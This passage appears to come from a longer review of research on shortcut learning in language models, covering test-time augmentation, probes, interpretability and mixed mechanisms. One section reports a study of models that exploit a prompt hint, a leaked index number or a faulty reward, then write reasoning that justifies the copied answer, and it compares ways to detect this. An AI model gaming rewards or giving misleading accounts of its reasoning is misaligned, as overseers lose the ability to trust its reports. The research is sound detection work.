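Retraining the last layer requires labeled examples, and the new layer may learn something from them that the old model hadn't learned. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) avoid this by leaving the model unchanged. They make a version of the input for each value of a known cue, run the model on every version and average its predicted probabilities.

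In one of Matton and colleagues' tasks, a model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is an attorney or a paralegal. In the training data, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. The test data reversed those percentages. For each test biography, the researchers had another language model write one version about a man and one about a woman, changing nothing else.

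Averaging works because, under their assumptions, the cue shifts every prediction by a fixed amount. If f*(x) is the probability of "paralegal" given only the relevant content of text x, the model's prediction for the version with cue value s satisfies

log-odds(prediction) = log-odds(f*(x)) + λ(s)

Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the shift λ(s) depends on how much more common the cue value is among paralegals than among attorneys. The shift is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, for women and −2.94 for men. Suppose the chance that the person is a paralegal, based on the content alone, is 73%, a log-odds of 1. The model predicts about 98% for the version about a woman and 13% for the version about a man. The average of the two predictions is 55%, whichever version the tester started with.

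That average is too close to 50%, so the method can produce poorly calibrated probabilities. But a biography with stronger evidence for "paralegal" always gets a higher average, so the ranking is the same as if the model had used only the relevant content.

In the other task, a model judges whether a solution to a math problem is correct. The cue is a final sentence giving the user's opinion. In training, 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones came with "I think this solution is incorrect". The test again reversed the correlation.

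The table gives average AUROCs for six open language models on the reversed tests. An AUROC of 0.062 means a correct solution ranked above an incorrect one only about 6% of the time. Matton and colleagues trained each model once to predict every token of the text and once to predict only the label.

| Task and training | Original input | Average over edits | Model trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
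| Occupation, every token | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Math, every token | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Math, label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |

On the occupation task, models that ranked people mostly by gender still responded to the rest of the biography almost as well as models trained on balanced data. Like the Waterbirds networks, they had learned the task but gave too much weight to the cue.

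Some of that ability came from earlier training. Without fine-tuning, the same models reached 0.792 on occupation and 0.609 on math when Matton and colleagues averaged over the edits. Scores were higher after fine-tuning, which suggests that the models learned something about the intended task even from heavily biased data.

The last row differs from the others because averaging recovered much of the lost performance but still left the models well below those trained on balanced data. With a weaker correlation in training (75% instead of 95%), averaging gave 0.796, slightly above the balanced model's 0.790. A very strong cue may therefore have kept the models from learning to check the mathematics, as well as overriding what they had learned.

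Matton and colleagues also tried weighting each edited copy by the probability that the model assigns to its text. On math, models trained on every token then reached an AUROC of 0.745, compared with 0.688 for balanced training. They suggest that the weights contain information about the label. A model trained on biased data assigns a higher probability to "I think this solution is incorrect" after a solution that looks wrong, so the weights act as a second prediction. This weighting could improve answers, but equal weights give a cleaner diagnosis.

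The method works only if the tester knows the cue and all its values and can change it without changing anything else. In the math task, the tester does this by replacing one sentence. The biography edits are riskier because the model that writes them could alter other details. The six models are small, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, and none is among the strongest models of 2026.

### Evidence from inside the model

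A tester with access to a model's internal activations can also look for the cue there, usually with a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as the background of a photo, from the activations. As the heart recordings showed, a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. If the bird network gives its background feature a weight of 0 and its other feature a weight of 1, a probe can read the background perfectly, but changing the background would never change the network's answer.

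Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, looked for a better sign of use. Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data with a known shortcut, then trained one probe for the right answer and another for the cue. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. Singh measured how closely the two directions aligned, using the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

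|cos(w_c, w_s)|

Here w_c is the direction for the right answer and w_s is the one for the cue. The measure is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line.

In one experiment, negative movie reviews appeared in capital letters and positive ones in lowercase. When 99% of the training reviews followed this pattern, Llama's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. In a separate run with more training data, the alignment ended at 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. In another experiment, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Probes easily detected this cue, but the alignment was below 0.01, and Gemma still scored 84.2% without the cue.

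Singh concludes that alignment is a reliable sign of harmful reliance on a shortcut. The results for Llama don't fit this conclusion well. In the experiment with speaker labels, Llama scored about 30 points higher with the cue than without it. In a third experiment, on word overlap, the alignment was higher but the gap was half as large.

Alignment between probes doesn't measure how much weight the rest of the network gives the cue, which may explain the mismatch. In the bird network, for example, the bird and background features can be perpendicular, so their alignment is zero, while the last layer gives the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 2. The background then determines the answer whenever the two conflict.

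Singh also added a penalty on alignment during training, which raised accuracy in the experiments on capital letters and word overlap but not in the one on speaker labels. These gains should be replicated, because they come from a single random seed and all four are exactly 10.0 percentage points. A more direct test of whether a model uses a cue is to delete the cue's direction from the activations and see whether the answers change, as Mussabayeva and colleagues did with heart and brain recordings.

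When a model writes out its reasoning, the point at which it becomes confident in an answer may help show whether the reasoning produced that answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, interrupt the reasoning after each step and measure how concentrated the model's probabilities for the answer are. A model that is working out the answer should become more certain as it goes, whereas one that took the answer from a hint may be almost certain from the start and then write steps to justify it.

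The test covered three situations. In the first, the prompt attributed the right answer to a Stanford professor. In the second, the question's index number was the right answer, a pattern the model had learned to exploit in training. In the third, training had rewarded any answer divisible by 5. A response counted as shortcut reasoning if its answer passed with the hint or the faulty reward and failed without it.

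| Detection of shortcut reasoning in math | Early certainty (F1) | GPT-4o reading the reasoning (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint | 0.732 | 0.641 |
| Answer hidden in the index number | 0.904 | 0.622 |
| Faulty reward | 0.906 | 0.602 |

These scores are for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. On programming questions with the professor's hint, early certainty scored 0.633, barely higher than the 0.627 from reading the reasoning.

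Early certainty doesn't prove that a model took a shortcut, because the question may be easy enough to answer without one. This is less likely in Zhang and colleagues' data than in ordinary use, since they used only challenging math questions. Their definition also mislabels some responses. A model that solves a problem in half of its attempts may fail without the hint by chance, and a model that copied the hint but could also have solved the problem counts as reasoning faithfully. Because the internal signal was validated against this behavioral test, the test's errors weaken that validation.

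### Different mechanisms, same answers

More tests can rule out particular explanations, but no finite set of tests leaves only one. For any set of test photos, we can describe a classifier that labels them all correctly but relies on the background for every other photo. That classifier is contrived, but the same problem arises in practice when testers don't think to vary a cue. For example, if every test photo came from the same camera, none of the tests could detect reliance on something peculiar to that camera.

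If two classifiers agree on 3,000 photos chosen at random from one source, they probably disagree on no more than about 0.1% of all photos from that source. They could still reach their answers in completely different ways, and disagree much more often on photos from other sources.

Looking inside the model doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation into Spanish, where the word for "the" depends on the gender of the noun. Suppose that in the training data every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man, and that a neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would suggest a bias, or "male", which wouldn't. The training data can't show which, just as the stars and moons couldn't separate shape from position. Testing the neuron on a sentence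 about a male nurse would help, because he is male but not a doctor.

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A tester who thinks the neuron represents "doctor" should predict how it will respond to the male nurse, and check that the finding holds on other kinds of text. They cite a case in which researchers identified a feature for refusing requests in chat-style text, but it didn't generalize to web text.

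### A shortcut and a sound method in one model

The four invented classifiers each had a single way of reaching an answer. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that large language models usually have many. They call a model polyphonic if its answers come from several mechanisms that vary in reliability and can support, duplicate or override one another. On this view, asking whether a model uses a shortcut or a sound method can be misleading, because it may contain both.

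Some of their examples resemble the Waterbirds networks. One study found a mechanism in language models that correctly determines whether an argument is logically valid, and others that respond to whether its content is plausible. When a valid argument has absurd premises, the plausibility mechanisms can override the logical one. In a study on balancing parentheses, researchers raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% by amplifying the reliable mechanisms.

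A model can also contain a sound representation and use it badly. Vafa and colleagues trained a small transformer on taxi routes through Manhattan. The model nearly always gave legal turns but did much worse when they forced detours, and they concluded that it had not learned the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later recovered an accurate map from the model's activations and traced the errors to the mechanism that tracks the taxi's position on the map. The map alone would be weak evidence, but tracing the errors makes their explanation more convincing.

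The same wrong answer can therefore have several causes, which call for different remedies. If the model has no sound method for the task, it needs more training. If it has a sound method that stays inactive, gets the wrong input or is overridden by a shortcut, a smaller adjustment may be enough. If it can't do enough computation to finish the task, allowing more reasoning before the answer may help.

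A crude rule inside a model doesn't prove that the model's method is unsound. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, and another computes that the last digit is 5. Neither result is enough on its own, but together they give 95. Queloz and Beckmann call it a fallacy to infer from one such heuristic that the whole computation is a shortcut.

Good performance can be misleading too. In one reported case, a version of GPT-2 classified movie reviews reliably, but it did so partly by using the names of actors who appeared mostly in well-reviewed or badly reviewed films. Replacing an actor's name often reversed the classification.

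Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so it is unclear how often strong models contain a sound method that a shortcut overrides. The Waterbirds experiments show that this can happen in a simple case.
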